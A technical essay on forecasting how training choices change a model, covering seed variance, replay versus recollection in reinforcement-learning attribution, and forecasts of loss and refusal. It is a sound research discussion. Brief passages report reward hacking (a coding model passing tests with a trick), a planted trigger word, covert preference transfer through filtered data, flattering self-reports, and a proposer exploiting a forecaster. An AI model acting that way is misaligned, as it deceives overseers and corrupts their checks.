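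Fine-tuning results were less consistent. Later pre-training checkpoints were more stable starting points for image models, but for BERT, an older language model, the final checkpoint was the least stable of three on two language tasks. An OLMo model fine-tuned on mathematics problems also became less stable with longer pre-training. A late fork may therefore not preserve the original run. The presence or absence of a barrier also doesn't show whether the two models behave differently on a given request, so these results can't establish whether a model would still refuse.

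Earlier forking experiments gave each copy its own random batches after the fork, which corresponds to the fresh-seed reading. Repeating whole runs with new seeds tests the same reading from the start of training. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 additional pre-training runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines nine such runs of a 160-million-weight model on a test where accuracy is temporarily below chance. The lowest accuracy was 14.7% in one run and 36.3% in another, but in all nine runs, replacing a repeated name in the test sentences shifted the model toward the right answer.

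Studies of refusal show a similar pattern. In the experiment by Fraser and colleagues, the seed affected how harmful the models became, but fine-tuning made them more harmful in every case. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training an 8-billion-weight model. Changing the seed shifted the rate of unsafe answers by at most 2.3 percentage points and the rate of unnecessary refusals by at most 8 points. The largest effects of the training data were far bigger. With only two seeds per method, though, the comparison could easily miss a rare bad run.

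### What a limited number of reruns can establish

Suppose the developer makes ten fresh runs on each dataset and gets one refusal from A and seven from B. If the two datasets really had the same refusal rate, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time, so the developer has good reason to prefer B. The rates themselves remain uncertain, because seven refusals in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The result therefore doesn't rule out a forecast of 50% for B or one of 85%.

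Ruling out rare failures takes many more runs. If all ten runs on B had ended in refusal, the 95% upper bound on the chance of compliance would still be 26%. Lowering that bound below 1% would take about 300 runs, all ending in refusal.

More fresh runs would narrow these ranges, but they would not show how the run with seed 17 would have turned out. If hardware noise affected the original run and wasn't recorded, even repeated runs with that seed would show only what share of them end in refusal.

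For the largest runs, even ten repetitions are too expensive. Ten runs of the model that Ettinger and colleagues described would cost $27.5 million. Forking late is cheaper, but it leaves out any variation that arose before the fork. Suppose half of all pre-training runs lead to checkpoints from which B always produces refusal, and the other half to checkpoints from which it does so 40% of the time. The overall rate is 70%, but forks from any one checkpoint would give an estimate of either 100% or 40%. A developer who already has the checkpoint needs the rate for that checkpoint, but someone deciding whether to use B with future models needs the overall rate, and can only learn it by forking from several independently trained checkpoints.

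The remaining option is to repeat the experiment with smaller models. The PolyPythias models have at most 410 million weights, and applying their stability to a model a hundred times larger requires further argument. If a change of data has a consistent effect in small runs at several sizes, it is more likely, though not certain, to have the same effect in the large run. Small runs are weak evidence about a single request whose answer varies with the seed.

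## When the model produces its own later training data

Deleting an example from a fixed dataset leaves the other examples unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so a change early in training can alter the answers it generates and learns from later. Anyone predicting what would have happened without a particular early reward has to decide how to treat the data generated after it.

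OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of this in the company's own models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward tended to favour answers with these words. This made such answers more common, and supervised fine-tuning on the models' own answers could then strengthen the habit. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

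### A learner that affects its own data

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, gives a general model of this kind of training. Training takes T rounds. At the start of round t the learner has a state θ(t), such as its current weights. The next interaction z(t) might consist of a request, the model's answer and the reward. It comes from a probability distribution K, which can depend on the learner's state and on everything that has happened so far:

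z(t) ~ K( · | θ(t), z(1), …, z(t−1))

An update rule U then produces the next state:

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), z(t), w(t))

The weight w(t) is normally 1. Setting it to 0 switches off one update, so the interaction still happens but the learner doesn't learn from it. A function F measures a property of the final state, such as the model's chance of refusing a request.

The model attributes effects to events rather than to examples. If the same answer earns the same reward in round 3 and in round 300, Rege treats these as two events, because the learner was in a different state each time and had a different amount of training left.

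### Replay and recollection

Write h for everything that happened up to and including round t, and c for a continuation, meaning all the interactions after round t. Let V(h, c) be the final value of F when every update is on, and V_off(h, c) the value when the learner goes through the same interactions with the update in round t switched off. Replay keeps the continuation that the original run produced:

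Replay(h, c) = V_off(h, c) − V(h, c)

Recollection lets the altered learner generate a new continuation. If Q(c | h) is the probability of c in normal training and Q_off(c | h) its probability with the update off, then

Recollection(h) = Σ Q_off(c | h) · V_off(h, c) − Σ Q(c | h) · V(h, c)

where each sum covers all possible continuations. Rege calls this quantity the effect of a conditional intervention.

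Recollection leaves h unchanged because the weight takes effect only after the interaction in round t. On the tree of histories, this means going back to the point just after that interaction and taking a branch where the program skips the update. Later events can still happen in different ways, and recollection averages over the histories on that branch according to their probabilities. Holding the whole log fixed would turn recollection into replay, and holding less than h fixed would leave it unclear which event was altered.

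Unlike the coin toss after the declined bet, the later data in reinforcement learning depend on the event being altered, so there is no reason to hold them fixed. Collecting the data again therefore better matches what people normally mean by "what would have happened".

### A bandit with two rounds

Rege illustrates the difference with a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options and sees only the reward for the one it chose. Here the options can be refusing a request and complying with it. The learner's state is p, its probability of refusing, and the update works on the log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

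logit(p(t+1)) = logit(p(t)) + η · w(t) · R(t) · s(t)

The reward R(t) is 1 or 0. The factor s(t) is 1/p(t) after a refusal and −1/(1 − p(t)) after compliance. A reward of 1 therefore makes the chosen answer more likely, with a larger step if the answer was improbable, and a reward of 0 changes nothing.

Suppose the model starts with a 25% chance of refusing, the learning rate η is about 0.275, and a grader rewards refusals but not compliance. In round 1 the model refuses and is rewarded, which raises its chance of refusing from 25% to 50%. Without that update, the chance stays at 25%. The table shows what can happen in round 2.

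| Round 2 | Probability, first update on | Final chance of refusing | Probability, first update off | Final chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, earns a reward | 50% | 63.4% | 25% | 50% |
| Complies, earns nothing | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |

If the actual model refused in round 2, replay compares 50% with 63.4%, an effect of −13.4 percentage points. If it complied, replay compares 25% with 50%, an effect of −25 points. The average over the two logs is −19.2 points.

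For recollection, the altered model's final chance of refusing averages 0.25 · 50% + 0.75 · 25% = 31.3%. The average in normal training is 56.7%, so the effect is −25.4 points. This effect is larger than the replay effect because a model that didn't learn from the first reward is also less likely to receive the second.

This form of recollection draws new random numbers after the altered event, but someone asking about a particular run might prefer to keep the original ones. Suppose the program makes the model refuse whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p, and the actual model refused in round 2. The number must have been below 0.5, and it was equally likely to be above or below 0.25. The altered model would therefore have had a 50% chance of refusing in that round too, and its final chance of refusing would average 37.5%. Replaying the same log gives 50%, and recollection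 with new random numbers gives 31.3%.

### When replay and recollection have opposite signs

Rege proves that the two effects can point in opposite directions. The proof keeps the same first round but makes the second learning rate greater than 1 and has the grader reward nearly everything. For example, the second rate could be 2, and the grader could reward every refusal and 99% of compliant answers. If the model starts with a 50% chance of refusing, a single reward in round 2 raises that chance to 98.2% if the model refused and lowers it to 1.8% if it complied.

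Under replay, switching off the first update makes the final model more likely to refuse, by about 1 percentage point on average. If the log contains a rewarded refusal in round 2, the altered model takes a step twice as large because it starts with only a 25% chance of refusing. It ends at 99.9% instead of 98.2%. If the log contains rewarded compliance, it ends at 2.3% instead of 1.8%. Only unrewarded compliance, which has a 0.5% chance, leaves the altered model less likely to refuse.

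But the altered model would refuse in round 2 25% of the time instead of 50%, and round 2 almost entirely determines the outcome. The recollection effect is −23.4 points. Someone who relied on replay would conclude that the first reward had made the model slightly less likely to refuse, when it had made refusal much more likely.

The theorem concerns a small change in the weight. In this example, increasing the first weight lowers the final probability of refusal under replay at a rate of 0.018 per unit of weight, and raises it under recollection at a rate of 0.246. Rege also explains the result informally, using a zero reward that pushes the learner toward the better option, but a zero reward has no effect under the paper's update rule, and the proof uses a reward of 1. Because the second step is enormous, the example shows what is possible rather than what is typical in training.

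### Splitting the effect in two

The recollection effect is the sum of two terms:

Recollection(h) = Σ Q(c | h) · [V_off(h, c) − V(h, c)] + Σ [Q_off(c | h) − Q(c | h)] · V_off(h, c)

The first term is the average replay effect. The second is the effect of the shift in the data, which occurs because the altered learner produces some continuations more often and others less often. In the first bandit, the terms are −19.2 and −6.3 points. In the second bandit, they are +1.0 and −24.4 points, so nearly all of the effect comes from the shifted data. Rege proves the corresponding result for small changes in the weight.

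The second term is zero if the later data don't depend on the learner, as when a developer fine-tunes on a fixed dataset. Recollection then equals average replay, and the ways described earlier of altering fixed data need no correction. The term is also zero if every continuation leads to the same final value. It is large when the skipped update still affects the learner's state many rounds later, the data depend strongly on that state, and different continuations lead to very different models.

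For the bandit, Rege proves that the gap between recollection and average replay shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The replay effect generally shrinks only in proportion to the rate, so it becomes a good approximation when the steps are small enough. But the bound on the gap grows with roughly the square of the number of remaining rounds, and language models typically take a great many small steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, 1,000 rounds remaining and a chance of refusing that stays between 10% and 90%, the bound is 62.5, while the replay effect can't exceed 0.0025. The true gap may be tiny, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

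### Why replay information is not enough

A better replay method can't always close the gap. Rege proves that it may be impossible to work out the recollection effect even when we know the probability of every continuation in normal training and how the final model would turn out on each continuation for every possible weight on the altered event.

The proof constructs a family of two-round worlds that all look the same under replay. The first interaction is always the same, and the update sets the learner's state to w − 1, which is 0 with the update on and −1 with it off. In round 2, the world returns a 1 with probability

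σ(γ · θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ·θ))

and otherwise returns a 0. The number γ differs from world to world. F is simply whatever the world returned.

In normal training θ is 0, so the chance of a 1 is 50% whatever γ is. Every replay effect is zero, because F depends only on the second interaction and replay holds that fixed. The replay information is therefore the same in every world. But with the update off, the chance of a 1 is 11.9% in the world where γ = 2 and 88.1% in the world where γ = −2. The recollection effect is −38.1 points in the first world and +38.1 in the second, so no formula that uses only replay information can predict it correctly in both.

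The records don't show how the source of the data would respond to a learner in a different state. Developers who control the whole training process can find this out by restoring the state after round t and running the altered training. The theorem doesn't rule out this experiment, because it limits only what people can learn by analysing records. It is a more serious problem when some of the later data come from people whose reactions nobody can rerun.

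### When logged data are enough

Logged data do determine the recollection effect if the learner influences later data only through its own actions, and their probabilities are known. Each interaction then has three parts: a context x, such as a request; an action a, such as the model's answer; and a reward. Contexts and rewards may depend on past events but not directly on the learner's state. For any continuation, the ratio between its probability with the update off and its normal probability is

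Λ(c) = product over later rounds of π_off(a | x) / π(a | x)

where π(a | x) is the probability of the action in normal training and π_off(a | x) the probability with the update off. The unknown probabilities of contexts and rewards cancel out. Weighting normal continuations by this ratio gives the average final value under recollection:

Σ Q(c | h) · Λ(c) · V_off(h, c)

In the first bandit, the ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 if the model refuses in round 2 and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 if it complies. The weighted average is 0.5 · 0.5 · 50% + 0.5 · 1.5 · 25% = 31.3%. This matches the earlier figure, and calculating it doesn't require running the altered model.

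The method also requires a known update rule, a way to compute the final measure, and overlap, meaning that any continuation the altered learner could produce must have some chance of occurring in normal training. For example, if the original model never complied, its logs would contain no data on what happens after compliance.

Much reinforcement learning for language models could meet these conditions, since developers can compute the probability of any answer and often use fixed requests and automatic checks. The conditions fail if the model's behavior influences users' next requests in an unknown way. Rege shows that logged data again can't determine the effect in that case. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) discusses a similar problem in online advertising, where the ads on one page can affect whether users and advertisers come back. The paper treats pages as independent,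 but warns that this is true only up to a point and recommends tracking user and advertiser satisfaction as a check.

Even when the conditions hold, one training run produces only one continuation. In the bandit, a single log would give an estimate of either 25% or 37.5%, and only the average over many continuations from the same h gives 31.3%. A developer with enough compute to run all those continuations probably has enough to run the altered training directly.

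The ratios can also become extreme. *VESPO* (2026), which concerns training on answers from an earlier version of a model, explains that the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, and that its variance grows exponentially with the answer's length. If the altered model made each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the ratio for the answer would be about 21,000, and if it made each 1% less likely, about 0.00004. Recollection multiplies such ratios over every later answer in training, so a few continuations would dominate any estimate.

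### How much the shifted data matter in practice

Removing training data also changes the data the model later produces. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this change matters when estimating the effect of the removal. They made one estimate that ignored the change and one that included it, then retrained with newly generated later data and compared the results with both estimates.

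On two simulated walking tasks, including the change in later data made almost no difference to how well the estimates correlated with the retraining results. The correlation was 0.191 without the change and 0.192 with it on one task, and 0.218 either way on the other. On FrozenLake, a small navigation game, the correlation rose from 0.461 to 0.687, although the standard error of the lower figure was 0.161. Training on FrozenLake used a larger learning rate and had a flatter loss. In their analysis, Liu and colleagues associate both with a larger effect from shifted data, and they say that the effect need not always be small.

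The walking results are weaker evidence than they look. Correlations of around 0.2 mean that both estimates failed to predict most of what happened, so their agreement doesn't show that the true effect of shifted data was small. The tests also covered only two rounds of training, which gave a change in behaviour little time to reinforce itself.

Some methods avoid estimating long-term effects. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) recognise that each training sample shapes later data collection, but they look only at how recent data affected a nearby checkpoint. Rege offers a way to interpret such short windows, in which the data respond for L rounds after the event and their dependence on the learner is then frozen. Setting L to zero gives average replay, and extending it to the end gives full recollection. Short windows can mislead, though. In a simulated moon-landing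 game, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful at first but improved the final result.

Another weakness of replay is that a model may learn poorly from data that another model generated. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on Atari games. Both agents learned from the same data in the same order, but only one agent's actions produced the data. The other, passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. In a stricter test, they made an identical copy of a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on data from the original. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

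Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to wrong guesses about actions that are rare in the data. An agent that acts for itself tries those actions and learns that they are bad, while a passive agent never gets that correction. Their agents estimated the value of each action, which is not how developers usually train language models, so the problem may be larger or smaller for language models. But the finding shows that a poor result under replay might come from learning on data the model didn't produce itself, rather than from the missing event.

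Replay can still help improve a model. Liu and colleagues trained agents for up to five rounds, removed the data that appeared harmful, and retrained from the earlier checkpoint on what remained. Across six tasks, the agents had to collect an average of 42.8% less data to match standard training.

### "Without that early reward"

Replaying a training log can make an early reward look unimportant even when the model would not have behaved the same way without it. For example, a model learning to code might find a trick that passes the tests without solving the task. It is rewarded, uses the trick more often, and is rewarded for it 1,000 more times. If an investigator skips the first update and replays the log, the altered model still trains on those 1,000 rewarded uses and will probably learn the trick anyway. If it had generated its own data after the skipped update, it might never have tried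 the trick again.

Recollection allows for that possibility, but also for the model finding the trick by another route. *SimHack* (2026) reports that generating more answers per request can make this kind of cheating start earlier, possibly because a rare behaviour is more likely to turn up and the rewards then reinforce it. If the altered model would use the trick once in 1,000 answers, it has a 99.3% chance of finding it again with 5,000 answers left in training, but only a 9.5% chance with 100 left. The forecast could therefore be badly wrong about a reward at the start of training and mostly right about the same reward near the end.

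In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested a similar claim by training a language model with 1.5 billion weights to produce the nonsense word "QZXBT" whenever a request contained "frobnitz". After a short stage of supervised training, the model earned bonus rewards for some answers containing "QZXBT". Retraining without the answers that had earned a bonus reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs with different random seeds. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

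The bonuses clearly contributed, but with the first seed the model retrained without them still produced the word on about 65% of test requests. For that seed, it would have been correct to predict that the model would produce the word less often without the bonuses, but wrong to predict that it would not produce it at all. The experiment gave bonuses throughout training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of early ones. Nautiyal also does not say whether the retrained models generated new answers, so it is unclear whether the figures measure replay or recollection.

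Attempts to find the answers responsible for the planted behaviour without retraining the model were unreliable. Several methods compared the gradient from each training step with the gradient for that behaviour. On two of three seeds, ranking the steps by gradient size did as well or better. When Nautiyal scored individual answers instead, the result for one checkpoint changed after the model generated a new set of answers.

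A forecaster also has to specify what "without that reward" means. In the bandit, skipping the update and giving a reward of zero have the same effect. The training method in Nautiyal's experiment scores each answer relative to others for the same request, so removing one answer's bonus also changes what the model learns from the other answers.

As with the choice between A and B, the forecast should be a probability. In the first bandit, recollection supports predicting that the model would be about 25 percentage points less likely to refuse, but not that it would comply.

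For a large model, it may not be possible to isolate the effect of one training choice. OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins only after GPT-5.5 had started training, and that model mentioned them more often even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models mention goblins less, that alone won't show how much of the drop came from removing the reward.

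## How well forecasts made before training have done

A developer who can train on only one of two options can still test a forecasting method on other completed training runs. Researchers published several such tests in 2026. Most covered forecasts of loss or test scores. Fewer covered forecasts of conduct, such as refusing or giving unsafe answers, and these forecasts have been less accurate.

### Forecasts from the first fifth of a run

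The 682 runs in Zhao and colleagues' study were 150 each of pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, plus 232 that users had shared online. The researchers gave eleven language models the first 20% of each run's curve, its settings, a description and excerpts from the code, and had them estimate the curve at eight later points. The models made these forecasts shortly after training began rather than before it, but one experiment tested changes that took effect only later.

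To compare forecasts of loss with forecasts of reward, which have different units, the study uses a skill score. Let e be a forecast's average error over the eight points, and e₀ the error from simply repeating the last value seen. Then

skill = 1 − (geometric mean of e/e₀ over the runs)

A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than the baseline of repeating the last value, and a negative score means worse than the baseline. If a forecaster's error is a quarter of the baseline's on one run and one and a half times the baseline's on another, the geometric mean of the two ratios is √(0.25 · 1.5) = 0.61, so the skill score is 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. Runs from the same source and stage of training form a group, and each group counts equally.

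On loss curves, the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached a skill of 0.66. The best curve fitter, which extrapolates only from the early curve, reached 0.62. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead came from fine-tuning runs, since the two were level on pre-training runs. Rewards in reinforcement learning are much noisier, and on these Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve fitter. About a third of that lead came from reading the description and code. On the runs that users had shared, which often had sparse logs, Claude Opus 5's skill was only 0.31.

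All these runs were public, so the language models' training data might have included some of the results. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.74 on 129 later runs, which suggests that their forecasts did not rely only on memorized results.

The experiment closest to the choice between A and B used 72 new runs of a small model, in 36 pairs that differed only in whether they included a code change. The change froze the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, from step 150 onward, which was after the part of the curve that the forecasters saw. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs, whereas picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark would have been right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

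This is good evidence about a counterfactual because the researchers ran both options with the same seeds. But all 36 pairs test the same code change, so they amount to one correct judgement that held across different seeds and settings. The effect was also large. In one of the study's controlled sets of runs, it was about 20 times the standard deviation in final loss between runs that differed only by seed, which was 0.006. A second change altered the length of the final stage of training, when the learning rate falls, and Claude Opus 5 was right for 73% of 33 pairs.

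Forecasts like these could save computing time. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten sets of pre-training runs, continuing only the run in each set that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. On average, the gap between that run's final loss and the best in its set was within 1% of the set's range of final losses. Continuing whichever runs were ahead took much more training to get equally close. The forecasts gave no such advantage for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

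No method reliably flagged runs that would fail. The test included 100 failed runs and 200 similar healthy ones. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41% of the failures. The only method that did better was a monitor that tracked the quantity used to define many of the failures.

### Forecasts from a description alone

Forecasting an experiment's result before it starts is harder because there is no early training curve to extrapolate from. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing when used off the shelf.

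Newer models do much better on a similar task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments in nine settings and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each proposed change would improve on a reference recipe. They scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the changes in the right order and 0 if the forecast order is unrelated to the right one. Across five settings, the correlation averaged 0.506 when the model had only the description and 0.774 when it also had the results of earlier experiments in the same setting. In a comparison of 13 models on one setting, the weakest model with past results outperformed the strongest without them.

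Past results can also mislead when the reference recipe differs. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve the loss by 0.018, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the reference recipe already used Muon, and the change made the loss worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, working from the description alone, had predicted that the loss would worsen by 0.035. A forecast about a training choice therefore has to specify what the developer would do instead.

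The forecasts predicted the median gain over all the runs an experiment might produce, although each record contains the gain from only one run. The median works well for loss but poorly for a single refusal, because the developer needs to know the refusal rate. In the running example, seven runs in ten under B end in a refusal, so the median outcome is a refusal, but it would also be a refusal if the rate were 51% or 99%.

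### Short trials and early signs

Another way to forecast a checkpoint's response to training is to train it a little and measure the result. Its current scores may not be enough. In the experiment by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, for example, a forecaster who saw only the branches' nearly equal refusal rates would have misjudged the later drop in at least one branch by about 4 percentage points.

In *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove a general version of this limit and try to get around it. They briefly train four copies of a checkpoint, each in a different standard way, and record how five abilities change. They use these changes, along with what they learned from other model families, to predict how the checkpoint will respond to other training. They sealed their predictions for a new family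 before looking at the outcomes. On GLM-4-9B, two versions of the method had 71.8% and 78.3% less squared error than a forecast based on current scores. However, one version got the direction of change in science wrong at all 27 checkpoints.

Their method predicts the average response over the randomness of training, so it can't distinguish one seed from another. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) forecasts individual seeds. Howe trained 30 very small networks that differed only in their seed and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated sequence, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Before gaining this ability, each network formed an internal component that attends to the previous token. The order in which the networks formed this component almost exactly matched the order in which they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median warning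 of 975 steps.

Howe then fixed a rule that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the component, and tested it on new runs. The rule held for all ten runs of a wider network and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. It failed when the learning rate was halved, which more than doubled the delay. It also failed in a language where the component was useful for another reason and formed in ten networks that could never gain the ability.

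The method needs a known early sign and a run already in progress. A developer who chose A could use it to forecast the rest of that run, but would have to start training on B to learn anything about B.

### Forecasting conduct from the training data

The forecasts so far concern performance, but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict unintended changes in behavior without any training. Some of their datasets came from a model prompted to love pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then filtered the data until it appeared unrelated to the subject. One dataset consists of lists of numbers. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious, but training on such data can still pass on the preference.

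Their method uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. The researchers run every training example through the untrained model, take the hidden state at the last token, and average over the n examples:

h(l) = (1/n) · Σ hᵢ(l)

where l is the layer. They then ask the same model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the average to its hidden states a(l) as it answers:

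ã(l) = a(l) + α · h(l)

The scaling coefficient, α, sets the strength. The forecast is the share of answers that name the subject. For the panda data, making the forecast took 449 seconds of processor time, compared with 2,519 for the actual training.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B as percentages of answers. The control data came without any instruction to love the subject.

| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training on the biased data | After training on control data |
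|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 13.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 9.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

For three of the control results, the table repeats the rate before training because the change was below a threshold.

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but far too low, at 22% when the result was 98%. The forecast for New York was in the wrong direction. The average error across the four subjects was 40.5 percentage points, only slightly better than the 46 points from predicting no change.

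The New York result also depends on what the model trained on the biased data is compared with. Training on the control data lowered the preference even further, to 0.8%, so most of the fall had nothing to do with the hidden bias. Compared with the control, the biased data raised the preference by 2.6 percentage points. Someone choosing between two datasets needs this comparison rather than one of the same model before and after training.

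The choice of α is a more serious problem. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported "the best result", which an appendix describes as the one from the largest α at which the model still writes coherently. If "best" meant closest to the trained model, they used the outcome to help choose the forecast. If it meant the strongest visible effect, the method is biased toward predicting increases, which might explain its failure on New York. Small changes in α can change the forecast a lot. In a test on the Reagan data with various numbers of examples, the forecast was 17.6% to 21.4% at α = 2 but 0% to 11.6% at α = 3. A fairer test would fix α using some datasets and then forecast the results for others.

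The same method predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts. Before training the rate was 40.75%.

| Training data | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, some about safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Ordinary instructions, none about safety | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

All four forecasts correctly predicted an increase. But the method predicted that both sets of instructions would do more harm than both sets of code, and the opposite happened. A developer who used these forecasts to find the safest dataset would have picked the insecure code. However, the actual results span only six points, and Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point gap between two seeds, so one result per dataset can't firmly establish the true order.

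### Asking the model about itself

A simpler approach would be to ask the checkpoint whether it would refuse. Blandfort and Pawar tested how well 12 models, some of them the same model with and without reasoning, predict their own current behaviour. The nine tests covered behaviours such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Each model estimated how often it would show each behaviour in various situations, and the researchers compared the estimates with measured rates.

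| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The same, with its measured record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same, with the exact test questions instead | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
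| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' predictions seem to reflect some information about how AI systems behave in general, but little that is specific to the model itself. Larger and newer models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. Answers were also more flattering when the question was about the model itself, with estimates for harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than when the same question was about a capable AI agent in general.

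Training Llama-3.3-70B on records of its own behaviour helped it only with the kind of question it had practised. Its accuracy at predicting features of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its descriptions of its general tendencies and its actual behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19.

None of these questions were about what a model would do after further training. A checkpoint that can't describe its current behavior is unlikely to be especially good at predicting how dataset B would change it. The developer would probably learn more from measuring similar models that have already had similar training.

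### When forecasts decide which runs take place

The tests had different targets, so their scores don't all measure the same thing about B. In most of the tests, the forecast could not affect the result it was scored on.

| Study | What it forecast | For which run | Could the forecast have affected the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Loss and reward | The actual run, or two runs with the same seed | No, the runs were already in the logs |
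| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Gains in loss, accuracy or speed | The median of the possible runs | Not in the tests above, but in a further test forecasts chose the experiments |
| Liu, Zhou and Wang | Changes in five abilities | The average over training randomness | No, the forecasts stayed sealed |
| Howe | When an ability appears | One seed, with its run in progress | No, the rule only observed the run |
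| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Preferences and unsafe answers | A typical run, with no seed specified | No, but the result may have affected the forecast |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Conduct | The existing model | Only when the researchers trained models on their own records |

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, use forecasts to train a model that proposes changes to a recipe. Another language model, GPT-6-sol, is never retrained and forecasts the gain from each change, defined as the loss of a reference recipe minus the loss of the single run that tests the change. The proposing model learns from these forecasts by reinforcement, so it comes to favour changes with high forecast gains.

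Forecasts here influence which experiments the second model proposes, though not how a given experiment turns out. Early in training, the forecaster could pick the better of two proposals 72% of the time. With only its original 100 records to draw on, its accuracy fell to 37% by the end, which is worse than chance, because the second model had learned to make proposals that the forecaster overrated. For example, in one setting the forecaster predicted that a certain optimizer change would help when it actually did harm, and the share of proposals using that change rose from 30% to 79%.

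Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by periodically running the proposals with the highest forecasts and giving the forecaster the results. The forecaster's accuracy then stayed between 61% and 69%, and the share of proposals using the harmful change fell to 8%.

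## Forecasts that change the training they describe

A forecast can change how a training run turns out if the developer reads it before the run. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that the model will refuse if the developer trains on dataset B. The developer may add refusals to B if the probability is low, or conclude that B has more than it needs if the probability is high. A forecast is performative if announcing it changes the probability of the event it describes.

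Below, "trained on B" includes training on any version of B that the developer edits after reading the forecast. If the phrase meant only the original dataset, any edit would leave the forecast untested.

### Reaction functions

Let f(p) be the chance of refusal after the forecaster announces p. Heitzig (2026) calls f the reaction function in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. The paper treats the announcement as an intervention, do(forecast = p), so f varies with p only through the effects of the announcement itself. If nobody reacts, f is constant, and for B it equals 0.7 whatever the forecaster announces.

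A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after its announcement, so that f(p) = p. Take a developer who corrects for the forecast a little at a time:

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.4p

A forecast of 70% is correct for B as it stands, but publishing it makes the developer relax, which lowers the chance of refusal to 62%. Publishing 62% instead raises the chance to 65.2%. If the published forecast is p, the resulting chance of refusal is 0.9 − 0.4p, so the only forecast that stays correct after publication is p = 0.9/1.4, or about 64.3%.

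Economists argued about forecasts that change the outcomes they predict long before machine learning. Heitzig traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1928 denied that correct public predictions of social events were possible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public prediction exists if people's reactions are continuous, meaning a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

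For a single probability, a self-consistent forecast must exist if f has no jumps. Because probabilities lie between zero and one, the difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must equal zero somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1. For forecasts over several outcomes, the 1954 proofs used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

A self-consistent forecast is no longer guaranteed if the developer acts on a strict threshold. Suppose that a forecast below 50% makes the developer add so many refusals that the chance of the predicted behavior rises to 90%, while a forecast of 50% or more makes the developer remove safety data to save money, which lowers the chance to 30%. Neither result falls within the range of forecasts that produces it, so no forecast is self-consistent.

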